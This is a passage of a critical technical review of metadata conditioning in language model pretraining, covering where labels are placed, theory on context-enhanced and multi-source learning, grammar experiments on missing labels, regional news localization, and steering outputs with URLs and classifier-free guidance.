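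Conflict can't fully explain the loss, because a predictor can ignore a second label, so adding one never makes the best possible prediction worse. The loss must come from how the network learns, or from testing it without any labels. A model trained with two informative labels may learn to rely on them and get less practice inferring the same information from the text. Some of these runs may also have done worse by chance.

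The result is relevant to StepFun's production model, whose labels combine four kinds of metadata. *Step 3.5 Flash* doesn't separate their effects, so it can't show whether fewer kinds would have worked better. StepFun's data is also much more varied than FineWeb-Edu, where a language label, for example, would be pointless because all the text is in English.

### Labels after the text

A model reads from left to right, so a label at the end of a document can't help it predict the words before it. It can only give the model an additional task. For a text x and a label M, training with the label in front minimises

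−log p(x | M),

while training with the label at the end minimises

−log p(x) − log p(M | x).

The second term rewards the model for extracting the label from the text. Fan and colleagues call this an auxiliary task and found that it could also speed up training, though usually less than putting the label before the text did. Predicting the free description of topic and format worked best, raising the average to 47.3% and saving about 20% of the training tokens.

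This matches the average for the same description placed in front. Position mattered much more for URLs, with 47.7% in front and 46.8% at the end.

In the first phase of its training, StepFun put the label in front but also trained the model to predict it. By the rules of probability,

−log p(M) − log p(x | M) = −log p(x) − log p(M | x),

so StepFun's total loss and the loss for a label at the end are the same quantity for any one joint distribution over labels and texts. The networks still learn different things, because one predicts text from labels and the other predicts labels from text.

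The coarse quality score seems to work better than the fine one at the end of a document, although the fine score works better at the front. Fan and colleagues propose that predicting an exact score makes the model specialise too much. Probes give this some support. The model that predicted fine scores encoded quality slightly better than the one that predicted coarse scores, but it encoded topic less well, especially in its early layers.

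But the difference in benchmark averages comes entirely from Social IQA, on which the model with fine scores got 36.5% and the one with coarse scores got 40.6%. Both models average 48.0% on the other eight benchmarks. A weak result on a single benchmark is not enough to support a rule about which labels belong at the end.

### Tokens that carry no information

Fan and colleagues put the same five tokens before almost every document, so the tokens couldn't group documents or reveal anything about the text. The model trained with them still averaged 47.1% over three runs, 0.4 points above the unlabelled model.

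The researchers attribute the gain to a label the model created itself, since its attention to the five tokens varied with a document's quality. This is weak evidence, because attention depends on a document's words and would likely differ somewhat between good and bad writing even if the difference served no purpose. The prefix of a URL, for example, gets a lot of attention but doesn't help. A better test would prevent the model from varying its attention to the five tokens by document during training, and check whether the gain disappears.

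Some of the gain from a label may not come from its content. The fine quality and topic labels gained about 0.6 points over the unlabelled model, but only 0.2 over the model with five meaningless tokens. The full URL still gained 0.6 points over the model with meaningless tokens. Empty markers alone gave no benefit, so having any constant tokens in front is evidently not enough, and it is unclear why five more should help.

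### Explanations for the gain

Labels in the training text would make no difference to an ideal learner's predictions on unlabelled text, because the best prediction would still be the mixture formula's sum over all possible sources. Any lasting gain from labels must therefore come from how a limited network learns from a limited amount of text. Gao and colleagues propose two ways this might happen, and Fan and colleagues' copying effect is a possible third.

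Gao and colleagues' first hypothesis is that the model learns to prioritize useful sources, as if it were adjusting its own data mixture. This would explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's special token was so effective. It could also hold when the labels are random strings, since the model could learn which strings precede useful text. But the training loss weights every token equally, regardless of usefulness, so a label can at most help the model keep what it learns from different sources separate.

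Placing a coarse quality score before the text gave no gain, which also fits the hypothesis badly, since this score was the most direct signal of usefulness that anyone tested. But FineWeb-Edu excludes every page with a score below 3, so there were few bad pages left to identify. A fairer test would attach quality scores to a corpus that still contains bad pages.

Their second hypothesis is that labels help the model build better-organised internal representations, without any judgement about which group is better. The strongest evidence for this is the results for labels at the end. Those labels can't affect how the model processes the text before them, but learning to predict them could still improve the features the model extracts from that text.

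Probes provide a harder test of the hypothesis. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, putting labels before documents made a document's topic easier to read from the model's activations than in the unlabelled model, and fine labels helped slightly more than coarse ones. But coarse labels also made the topic easier to read, and they didn't raise the benchmark average. Better-organised topic information is therefore not enough to produce better answers. The hypothesis is also rather vague, since nobody has specified which kind of organisation would help with which benchmark.

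Copying words from the URL explains the rapid fall in training loss but not the benchmark gains. A random string and a quality score such as 3.7 both raised the benchmark average, though neither contains any of the document's words. The path alone reduced training loss almost as much as the full URL but produced a smaller benchmark gain. Copying may even be slightly harmful, because the model learns little from words it can copy from the label.

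None of these explanations accounts for all the results, and more than one may be partly right. Two theoretical papers take different approaches to the question and prove more than the experiments can, but about simpler situations.

### How helpful context can speed up learning

*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) studies training with helpful text in front of each example. This text is in the model's context, but the loss doesn't include its tokens. Metadata conditioning is one case of this, and the paper cites Allen-Zhu and Li's special token and MeCo as motivation.

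The task is an artificial translation with d steps. Each step shifts every character in a string one place to the left, moving the first to the end, and then replaces pairs of characters according to a phrasebook. For example, a rule might turn "a b" into "C D". Each output character depends on 2d input characters, and the model has to produce the output without writing down the intermediate steps.

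The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a translation task with five steps. They first trained the model to use phrasebooks in its prompt, with a new random set for each example. Then they fixed one set and trained the model to translate with it, showing the relevant rules before each example and gradually removing them until none remained. The final test had no phrasebook. The model needed about a tenth as many examples as one trained without seeing the rules.

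Accuracy stayed near random guessing when training used wrong rules, when it never left any rules out, and when it started from a model unable to use a phrasebook. A model learned a rule permanently only if leaving that rule out had increased the training loss. Similarly, MeCo's cooldown and Fan and colleagues' 10% of documents with empty labels both train the model without the label some of the time.

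The theory makes the difference precise. Let n be the number of characters in each alphabet. Zhu and colleagues prove that the difficulty of learning the translation from inputs and outputs alone, as measured by its statistical query dimension, is at least n raised to a power proportional to d. For learning methods that rely on averages over examples, which include ordinary gradient training, this means that the training text needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With the phrasebooks in view and rules left out one at a time, a search procedure needs an amount of text that grows no faster than

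n⁶ × d × log d.

This second result applies to a simplified model of a network that already knows how to use a phrasebook. Layer i of the simplified model combines the rules in the prompt, Cᵢ, with the rules stored in its parameters, Wᵢ:

Vᵢ₊₁ = HardMax(Cᵢ + Wᵢ) × Shift(Vᵢ).

Vᵢ represents the string before step i, Shift moves its characters, and HardMax picks the strongest rule for each pair. When one rule is missing from Cᵢ, the output is right only if Wᵢ contains that rule. The other rules are all correct, so an error can clearly be traced to the missing one. When many rules are missing, an error has many possible causes. Zhu and colleagues found that the gradient identified the correct rule less often in this case.

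Their proof that gradient descent itself learns quickly covers only two steps, where the amount of text needed grows at most as n⁴. They conjecture that it is also fast with more steps, and the simplified model quickly learned a ten-step translation in a simulation.

The comparison with source labels is suggestive but loose, because a phrasebook contains the rules that the model has to learn, while a web domain contains none of the facts on the page. A random string contains no information until the model has seen several documents labeled with it. After that, it could point to what the model has already learned about the site and help the model assign each error to the right cause. Wrong phrasebooks failed, which suggests that shuffled source labels should also fail, but Gao and colleagues did not include shuffled labels as a control in their comparison.

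After learning to translate perfectly, the model correctly completed rules from the final phrasebook less than 1% of the time, about the same as guessing, and almost never completed rules from the earlier ones correctly. A model can evidently use information from text excluded from the loss without being able to reproduce it. Asking a model about its labels may therefore be a poor way to find out whether it learned from them.

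### Sharing what sources have in common

In *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask whether one model trained on labelled data from K sources learns those sources better than K models each trained on one source. They assume that each source's distribution depends on some parameters of its own and some that all sources share. For language, the shared parameters could capture grammar and common facts, and a site's own parameters could capture its style.

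They measure error by total variation distance, half the total difference between the true and the estimated probabilities, averaged over sources. With n training examples, the error is at most

3 × √((log N + log(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N measures how many meaningfully different sets of distributions the model could represent. A single model has to learn the shared parameters only once, so its N is no larger than that of K separate models. In the cases that Wang and colleagues work out, dividing the single model's error bound by that of the separate models gives

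√(1 − ((K − 1)/K) × β),

where β is roughly the proportion of parameters that the sources share. With ten sources and β = 0.9, the ratio is 0.44, so the single model's bound is less than half as large. With β = 0, the ratio is 1 and there is no advantage.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distributions exactly, that training finds the best fit to the data, and that every example has the correct label. The formula compares upper limits on the error, which may be far from the actual errors. In an experiment with image generators, where each class of picture counted as a source, the single model did better in all eight comparisons. Its advantage was larger with ten classes than with three, and when the classes were similar.

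The theorem compares a single model trained on several labeled sources with separate models that are each trained on one source and so need no labels. It shows that training on one source can improve a model's performance on another when the sources are labeled. The theorem has been cited in support of source labels, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on mixed sources does better with labels than without them.

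In Wang and colleagues' version of the theorem for text, each additional source adds only one short list of numbers to the model, and the rest of the network is shared. Dividing a corpus more finely therefore needn't make learning much harder, even though each source then has fewer documents. Whether the finer division is useful depends on how much the groups differ, and the theorem takes the groups as given. Explaining the gains from metadata conditioning would require a theory that covers both labelled and unlabelled training on the same mixture and compares the two models when they are tested without labels.

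## What happens when the label is missing at use

People rarely tell a language model which website its answer should come from, so a model trained with labels usually has to work without them. Gao and colleagues and Fan and colleagues measured their gains on unlabelled prompts, but most of those prompts contained five worked examples, which give a model plenty of evidence about the kind of text it is continuing. Higuchi and colleagues used artificial languages to study prompts that give less evidence. Training with detailed labels made their models far worse at continuing very short prompts but, in some cases, slightly better with longer ones.

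### Thirty-two artificial languages

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building sentences by replacing symbols. It starts with a single symbol, S, and replaces it with two or three symbols from the next level. It replaces each of those in the same way until it reaches the last level, whose symbols make up the sentence. In a probabilistic grammar, when several rules apply to the same symbol, one is chosen at random.

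Here is a small version with two levels. S becomes either AB or BA, and there are two sets of rules for replacing A and B. Choosing one option at each level gives four grammars, each with four possible sentences:

| Grammar | First level | Second level | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → AB | A → 01 or 100, B → 00 or 110 | 0100, 01110, 10000, 100110 |
| 2 | S → AB | A → 00 or 111, B → 01 or 101 | 0001, 00101, 11101, 111101 |
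| 3 | S → BA | A → 01 or 100, B → 00 or 110 | 0001, 00100, 11001, 110100 |
| 4 | S → BA | A → 00 or 111, B → 01 or 101 | 0100, 01111, 10100, 101111 |

Suppose all four grammars are equally common and a model has read 0010. Only grammars 2 and 3 can produce this opening, and they are equally likely to have done so. Grammar 2 continues with 1 and grammar 3 with 0, so the best prediction gives each symbol a probability of one half. A label identifying the grammar would make the next symbol certain. Sometimes the text itself soon provides the same information. After 11, grammars 2 and 3 are again the only candidates, and the next symbol shows which one produced the text.

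Higuchi and colleagues used five levels with two sets of rules at each, which gives 32 grammars. The sentences are 32 to 243 symbols long. A complete label has five parts, one for each level. They trained 12-layer transformers with labels that revealed none of the levels, the top one, the top three or all five.

Every sentence had five positions in front of it for the label. In the labelled runs, half of the sentences had a label in those positions, with blanks for any levels it didn't reveal, and the other half had only blanks. The unlabelled run had only blanks. All sequences therefore had the same number of extra tokens, so their presence alone can't explain a difference between the models. The loss covered only the sentence and its end marker, as in most of the experiments on real text.

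### Equal loss, unequal sentences

When the researchers left labels out of the test, all four models had the same average next-token loss. The models' losses also never differed by more than 0.0005 at any of the five positions compared, from the start of the sentence to the fiftieth symbol. When the test included labels, the models trained with labels had a much lower loss, so they had learned to use the labels.

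The models did differ when they had to write. Higuchi and colleagues gave each one the opening symbols of a sentence, let it write the rest without a label, and checked whether the whole sentence followed the rules. The table shows the proportion that did:

| Levels revealed in training | 1-symbol prompt | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
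| One | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given five symbols to start from, the unlabelled model completed 81% of sentences correctly, while the models trained with three and five levels of labels completed 7% and 0%, respectively. With 25 symbols, the model trained with three levels scored 0.88 and the unlabelled model scored 0.82. The reported spread at that length is about 0.03 for each model, so the evidence that labels help is much weaker than the evidence that they hurt. The model trained with one level did almost as well as the unlabelled model at five symbols and had the highest score at 25.

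The check accepts any sentence that the combined rules of all the grammars could produce, including some that no single grammar could. In the small example, it would accept 01101, which takes A → 01 from grammar 1 and B → 101 from grammar 2. A model can therefore pass even if it mixes rules from different grammars in one sentence.

The scores near zero are also hard to reconcile with the equal losses. If a model picks each symbol at random according to its own probabilities, and fewer than 1% of its sentences are correct, it must give all the correct completions together a probability below 0.01. On average, this adds at least ln 100, or 4.6, to its total loss over the rest of the sentence, compared with an ideal predictor. For a model that is right 81% of the time, the minimum increase is 0.2. Yet a difference of 0.0005 per symbol adds up to only 0.12 over the longest sentence.

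One possible explanation is that the models always wrote their most probable next symbol, so a tiny difference in probability could turn a correct sentence into an incorrect one. The results for one-symbol prompts fit this explanation, because the score of 0.20 has a standard deviation of 0.40, which is what five runs would give if every sentence was right in one run and wrong in the other four. If this is what happened, the table exaggerates how much the models differ in what they learned.

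The probes provide evidence that doesn't depend on the models' output. Higuchi and colleagues averaged each model's activations over five neighbouring symbols and trained one simple classifier per level to identify the rule set in use. They counted an answer as correct only if every level down to a given depth was right, so guessing all five levels would succeed about 3% of the time. When the models had read only five symbols, accuracy was near chance for those trained with three or five levels of labels and notably higher for the model trained without labels. Most of this gap was gone after 50 or 100 symbols. The other layers tested showed a similar pattern.

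### Inferring the label and using it

Higuchi and colleagues explain these results by dividing the prediction into steps. Let x be the prompt, y the continuation, j the label and G the grammar. In label-free use, the ideal prediction is

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) × Σ_G p(G | x, j) × p(y | x, G).

This is the mixture formula with an extra step for the label. The model has to infer the label from the prompt, determine which grammars are still possible given that label, and continue the sentence according to each of them. If the label reveals all five levels, only one grammar is possible, so the middle step is trivial.

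A model trained without labels has to infer the grammar from the text of every training sentence. A model trained with labels on half of its sentences learns to use the label in that half but gets no practice there at inferring it. If the label is then missing at use and the prompt is short, the model can infer the wrong label and produce a wrong continuation. A long prompt makes the label easy to infer, and the model benefits from having learned each grammar more easily with the label provided.

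The theory fits the probe results and the completed sentences, but it doesn't fit the losses well. The researchers suggest that labelled models are worse at inferring the label but better at using it, and that the two effects cancel out in the average loss. If so, labelled models should have a higher loss near the start of a sentence and a lower loss later. Higuchi and colleagues looked for this pattern and found almost no difference at any position.

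It is also unclear whether the labels themselves do harm, because each labelled model saw only half as many unlabelled sentences as the unlabelled model. Training an unlabelled model on half as many sentences would show how much of the deficit comes from seeing fewer of them. If that model could still complete five-symbol prompts, the labelled models must also have learned to depend on the labels.

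### Short and long prompts on real text

If the trade-off also applies to real text, models trained with labels should benefit more from longer prompts than models trained without them. Fan and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without five worked examples in the prompt. They began every prompt with empty label markers, the same format as in the unlabelled tenth of their training data. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks.

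| Label in training | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Empty markers | 46.7 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Full URL | 46.9 | 47.8 | +0.9 |
| Coarse quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 | +0.8 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 | +0.4 |
| URL and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 | +0.3 |
| URL, topic and format | 46.0 | 46.7 | +0.7 |
| URL, quality score, topic and format | 46.2 | 46.0 | −0.2 |
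| URL, then cooldown (MeCo) | 46.2 | 46.7 | +0.5 |

Training with URLs raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt included five examples, but by only 0.2 points when it included none. Fan and colleagues take this as confirmation of what Higuchi and colleagues found. The results for the other labels also fit the prediction. Adding examples raised the average for six of the seven models trained with labels, but not for the two trained without labels. Without examples, those two models beat every labelled model except the one trained with URLs alone.

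The zero-shot result for URLs depends heavily on one benchmark, WinoGrande. The model trained with URLs did better than the unlabelled one on seven of the nine benchmarks but scored 2.7 points lower on WinoGrande. Without WinoGrande, the gain from URLs is 0.6 points zero-shot and 1.2 points five-shot. The prompt still seems to matter, but less than the published averages suggest.

WinoGrande may be a special case because its questions are only a sentence or two long, so a zero-shot prompt gives the model very little evidence about what kind of text it is reading. All seven labelled models scored lower on it than both unlabelled ones. On LAMBADA, which provides a whole passage, none of the seven scored below the ordinary unlabelled model. The grammar experiments would predict this pattern, but it was found by looking through nine benchmarks after the results were known, and chance differences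 of a point or two are common on tests of this size.

One result on real text contradicts the grammar experiments, in which the most detailed labels hurt performance on short prompts the most and a label that revealed one level did almost no harm. The full URL, by far the most detailed label used on real text, gave the best zero-shot score, while a quality score with only three values gave one of the worst. A model may learn more from URLs, which would hide some of the harm. But the comparison gives developers no reason to choose a coarse label to protect performance on short prompts.

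Worked examples also show the form of the answer. Researchers could run a cleaner test by placing the same question after a short or long ordinary passage from a suitable source. Until someone does this, the five-shot gains that Gao and colleagues report are a poor guide to how much labels help a person who types a single question.

### How much unlabelled text a model needs

Gao and colleagues also trained a model with labels on every document and tested it without them. It averaged 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for a model that had never seen labels. On the harder ARC questions, its score fell from 42.7% to 28.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

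The unfamiliar format is a more likely cause of this failure than a lack of evidence about the source, which can't be the main reason because the prompts were five-shot. Every document in this model's training data came after a web domain, so the model never learned to predict a document with nothing in front of it. The models in the grammar experiments were trained on many unlabelled sentences and still failed on short prompts, which suggests a separate problem.

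A small amount of unlabelled text was enough to solve the format problem. Gao and colleagues tried leaving a tenth of the documents unlabelled, either mixed in throughout training or saved for a cooldown at the end. Fan and colleagues compared the same two approaches:

| Training | Gao and colleagues, five-shot | Fan and colleagues, zero-shot | Fan and colleagues, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
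| Labels throughout | 50.3 | not tested | not tested |
| 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled, mixed | 56.4 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Labels for 90% of training, then a cooldown | 56.7 | 46.2 | 46.7 |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, mixing and a cooldown each turned a loss of 5.4 points into a gain. The researchers prefer the cooldown because its gains were more consistent. On ARC-Easy, for example, the unlabelled model scored 75.1%, the mixed run 72.5% and the cooldown run 75.7%. But the averages for the two approaches differ by only 0.3 points, and each comes from a single run. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, mixing did better than the cooldown by 0.7 points zero-shot and 1.1 points five-shot, so it's still unclear which approach is better.

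Mixing also lets a developer use the model without labels at any point in training. But the cooldown is easier to add to an existing plan because it changes only the last part of the data.

The length of the cooldown made little difference. Cooldowns of 10%, 20% and 30% of training gave average scores of 56.7%, 56.8% and 56.2%. The drop at 30% comes almost entirely from CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, two of the ten benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that a long cooldown lowers performance. Gao and colleagues expect the best length to vary with model size and the amount of training data.

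It is less clear whether more unlabelled text would also help with short prompts. The trade-off theory suggests it would, because the model would get more practice at inferring the label. However, half the sentences in the grammar experiments were unlabelled, five times the share in either group's real-text runs, and the models trained with detailed labels still failed. Higuchi and colleagues instead recommend avoiding labels that reveal more than a model could infer from a typical prompt. Their one-level label worked well for this reason, but the results for URLs suggest that the rule may not hold for web text.

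### Regional news with and without labels

None of these experiments separates the effect of having labels in training from the effect of having them at use. *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), the first version of *MAPLE*, separates the two using regional news. Its example of a question whose answer depends on the reader's region is the colour of a bride's dress, which is typically white in the United States but often red in India and China.

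The English articles came from 17 countries on four continents. In the labelled runs, every article began with its URL, country and continent. This version covers 31 models, ten with 500 million parameters and 21 with 1 billion, each trained on about 41.9 billion tokens. The local models were trained on articles from a single continent, and the global models on articles from all four.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested the local models on 1,000 held-out articles from each continent, measuring perplexity for all four combinations of labels present or absent in training and at use. Models that had labels in both training and use predicted articles from their own continent better than models that never had them. Having labels only in training gave similar perplexities to having them only at use. Models trained with labels but tested without them did about as well as the fully unlabelled models,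 so the researchers concluded that labels in training do no harm when they are missing later.

The later version of the paper gives reason to doubt this conclusion. It reports exact perplexities for one pair of models with 1 billion parameters and a different network design, which the researchers trained to check that their results did not depend on the original design:

| Training | Labels at use | No labels at use |
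|---|---|---|
| With labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

The labelled model's perplexity was 6% lower than the fully unlabelled model's when labels were present at use, and 5% higher when they were missing. Without labels, the two models' 95% intervals overlap, at 10.09 to 10.79 for the labelled model and 9.62 to 10.29 for the unlabelled one. But both models were tested on the same articles, and much of the width of such intervals comes from some articles being harder than others, so the overlap doesn't mean that the gap is due to chance.

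The harm is unsurprising because these models, like the one that lost 5.4 points in Gao and colleagues' test, had labels on every training article. It may be fairly small here because news articles are much more alike than web pages in general, and the headline already provides a good deal of information about what follows. A cooldown might remove the harm. The table also shows that the unlabelled model did slightly better with labels in front of the text, although it had never trained with them.

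Mukherjee and colleagues found that a global model trained with URLs alone did better than one trained with URLs, countries and continents, even when they tested both without labels. They had expected the country and continent to add useful information. In the later version, they found that about 43% of the URLs contain a country code, usually in an ending such as ".uk", so the country and continent labels often repeat what the URL already shows.

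### Questions about local facts

To test knowledge directly, Mukherjee and colleagues used two versions of GPT-5.2 to write 800 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each continent, and had two people check the answers. They then trained the labelled and unlabelled global models to follow instructions and compared them on the questions that every model answered. The labelled model scored higher than the unlabelled one, and about the same as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model of similar size that was trained on far more data.

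This test doesn't measure how the labelled model performs without labels, because its instruction training and test prompts both included them. The unlabelled model had labels in neither, so some of the labelled model's advantage could come from having a country's name next to the question.

The later version uses a much larger test of 18,700 questions, which makes this problem easier to examine. Of these, 1,700 leave out the country even though the answer depends on it. One asks which pair of names a news report would use for kindergarten classes for four- and five-year-olds. The answer is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. On these questions, a 3-billion-parameter model with labels in both training and use scored 9.2 points higher than one with labels in neither. On the other 17,000, which name or clearly imply the country, it scored 2.1 points higher.

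Most of the larger gain may come from the label in the prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested existing models that had not been trained with labels. Adding the label to the prompt raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model's score by 8.8 points on the questions that leave out the country, but lowered it by 3.7 points on the rest. The labelled news model improved on both kinds. Training with labels may therefore help a model use a label without doing worse on the other questions, although these are different models with different training data.

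### Labels for regions the model has never read about

A label can also help little when training included no matching documents. In the first version of the study, Mukherjee and colleagues trained global models on articles from three of four continents, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Leaving out any continent raised perplexity, with and without labels, both on articles from that continent and on a test set covering all four. The increase was similar whichever continent was missing.

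A label affects which learned patterns the model applies. If the training data contains no articles from Asia, the model has learned nothing specific to the label "Asia", so supplying that label can't replace the missing articles. A URL might still help a little if it contains familiar words.

Leaving American news (from the United States, Canada and Jamaica) out of training usually did the least damage. To find out why, the researchers grouped the test articles by their representations in the model trained without American news. American and European articles mostly fell into the same groups, so the model had probably learned from British and Irish news much of what it needed to predict American articles.

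## Choosing a model's behaviour by naming a source or topic

A model trained on labelled text learns how text differs between labels, so a person can supply a label to get the kind of text they want. For example, someone who wants an encyclopedic answer can put Wikipedia's web address before a question, even one unrelated to Wikipedia. Labels for topic, quality or safety work the same way. A label's effect depends on how much it adds to what the prompt already shows, and on whether other people can write where the label goes.

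### Web addresses in the prompt

Gao and colleagues made up web addresses to suit their benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for the science facts in OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for the social situations in Social IQA. They didn't try alternatives, to avoid fitting the addresses to the test questions. Adding these addresses before the usual five-shot prompts raised the average score of their labelled 1.6-billion-parameter model from 56.7% to 57.2%, but raised the unlabelled model's average only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

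Each model answered the same questions with and without the addresses, so luck in training can't explain the changes. But the labelled model gained only 0.4 points more on average than the unlabelled one. The two gained about equally on some benchmarks, such as CommonsenseQA (1.4 points for the labelled model and 1.3 for the unlabelled one) and TruthfulQA (1.6 and 1.9). An ordinary model's training documents contain plenty of web addresses, so it can also use the word "quiz" in an address as a cue. About three quarters of the labelled model's advantage came from PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande, where it gained roughly two points in total and the unlabelled model lost about one.

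Five worked examples already show a model what kind of text it is continuing, so a web address should matter more without them. Gao and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, using the addresses of two real sites, the trivia site Fact Monster and the message board 4chan, which is known for offensive posts. The last row of the table gives the same model's five-shot scores for comparison.

| Prompt for the labelled model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
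|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no address | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| Zero-shot, boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Zero-shot, www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
| Five-shot, no address | 75.7 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 51.2 |

On CommonsenseQA, the trivia site's address raised the score by 6.2 points, about two thirds of the gain from five worked examples. It helped slightly more than the examples on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, but on ARC-Easy it added only 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 for the examples. A few characters can therefore help a model that has trouble inferring the source of a short prompt, by supplying some of the evidence the prompt lacks.

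The 4chan address lowered all four scores, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. This could be because posts on the site get facts wrong more often, or because school science questions are unusual there. The test also leaves out the unlabelled model. Since that model gained as much as the labelled one from an invented address on five-shot CommonsenseQA, some of the 6.2 points may have nothing to do with training on labels.

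No document in the training data came from factquizmaster.com, so the model could interpret the address only through its parts. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, benchmark scores improved just as much, so labels can help in training even when their wording means nothing. Choosing a behaviour by name does require meaningful wording, because nobody could make up a new random string that means "quiz site".

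### Toxicity with a Wikipedia label

Gao and colleagues tested whether a label can also make a model's writing less offensive. They generated 4,096 texts from each model, between 10 and 128 tokens long. In one condition, the model started from only the marker that begins every document, and in the other it started from the label en.wikipedia.org. The model chose each token at random from the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability, with a temperature of 0.7, which further favoured the most likely ones.

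They scored the texts with Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million online comments that people had rated. It gives each text an overall toxicity score and separate scores for categories such as insults and obscenity. The Wikipedia label lowered average toxicity for both models, but more for the one trained with labels. With the Wikipedia label, that model's average score was several times lower than the other model's score with no label.

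Neither model had seen a toxicity label, so the reduction came from what they had learned about Wikipedia, whose articles rarely contain insults. The label changes the text's subject and form as well as its tone, and the models were not responding to requests. The test therefore doesn't show that the label would keep a model's output polite when someone asks for an insult, or when the rest of the prompt looks nothing like Wikipedia.

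### Guided generation

A label in the prompt sometimes has only a weak effect. Fan and colleagues strengthened the effect by running the model twice for each new token, once with the label and once without, and exaggerating the difference between the two outputs. They took this method, called classifier-free guidance, from image generators.

A language model first computes a score called a logit for each possible token. It then turns the logits into probabilities, with each probability proportional to e raised to the token's logit. Let L₀ be a token's logit without the label and L₁ its logit with the label. The guided logit is

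L₀ + γ × (L₁ − L₀),

where γ, the guidance factor, is a number the user chooses. At γ = 0 the label has no effect, and at γ = 1 the result is the same as with the label in the prompt. Above 1, the label has more influence than it would in the prompt, and a negative γ pushes the text away from it.

One of Fan and colleagues' prompts begins "Common causes of balance problems in older people include". Suppose that only two words could come next, "falls" and "medications", and that a health label makes the second more likely. With invented logits, the calculation looks like this:

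| Guidance factor | Logit of "falls" | Logit of "medications" | Probability of "medications" |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.27 |
| γ = 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.88 |

The label moves the logits by −0.5 and +1.5. Guidance with γ = 1.5 moves them by −0.75 and +2.25, so a word that the label made more likely becomes even more likely. With γ = 4, the probability of "medications" would be over 0.999.

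Bayes' rule shows what the method favours. For an ideal predictor,

p(word | text, label) / p(word | text) = p(label | text, word) / p(label | text).

The right-hand side is a ratio that measures how much adding the word would raise the probability that the text has this label. Guidance raises this ratio to the power γ, so γ = 1.5 counts the same evidence one and a half times. As γ grows, the model increasingly selects words that are distinctive of the label over words that are just common in text with that label, and the output stops resembling any real source.

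In one example, Fan and colleagues labelled the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" as a personal blog on fashion and beauty. With γ = 1, the model wrote that his assassins feared his power, then moved on to Roman clothing. With γ = 2, it wrote that he was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup", and with γ = 4, because he wore too much jewellery.

The main test used 50 prompts about health and 50 about history, which the 1.5-billion-parameter models continued for 64 tokens. GPT-4o gave each continuation a single score from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, plausibility and relevance. Guidance used γ = 1.5, chosen by comparing GPT-4o's ratings at different values. The labels were a suitable website (Medical Xpress or Britannica), a topic with the format "knowledge article", or a quality score of 5, and each kind of label was tested on a separate model trained with labels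 of that kind.

| Subject and label | Labelled model, label-free | Labelled model, guided | Unlabelled model, label-free | Unlabelled model, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, website | 8.19 | 8.70 | 7.98 | 8.12 |
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 | 9.07 | 7.75 | 7.66 |
| Health, quality score | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.37 | 8.09 |
| History, website | 5.70 | 6.73 | 4.88 | 6.45 |
| History, topic and format | 5.35 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 6.04 |
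| History, quality score | 5.36 | 6.45 | 5.52 | 7.04 |

Guidance improved the ratings of the labelled models in all six rows. Putting the label in the prompt without amplifying it changed their ratings by at most 0.3 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that training with labels makes a model easier to steer.

The health results support them, because guidance barely helped the unlabelled model there. The history results are mixed. Guidance with a website or a quality score raised the unlabelled model's rating by about 1.5 points, more than it raised the labelled models' ratings. With the quality score, the unlabelled model also ended with a higher rating than the labelled models.

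The ratings are also noisy. Within each subject, the unlabelled model's three label-free scores should all measure the same thing, but they range from 7.75 to 8.37 for health and from 4.88 to 5.52 for history. A half-point difference between two cells therefore means little. The advantage of models trained with topic labels is larger than this noise in both subjects, but the other comparisons are less certain.

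A high rating also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When guided towards Medical Xpress, the model completed "Paris is known for" with a claim that the city was the home of discoveries including insulin and the X-ray, which scientists made in Toronto and Würzburg. The label gave the output a medical subject and a confident tone.

### Why topic labels steer without speeding up training

Fan and colleagues' coarse topic and format labels, which have 576 combinations, did not improve five-shot benchmark results when the test prompts had no label. They were still the most effective labels for guidance in both subjects, though they beat websites by only about 0.4 points.

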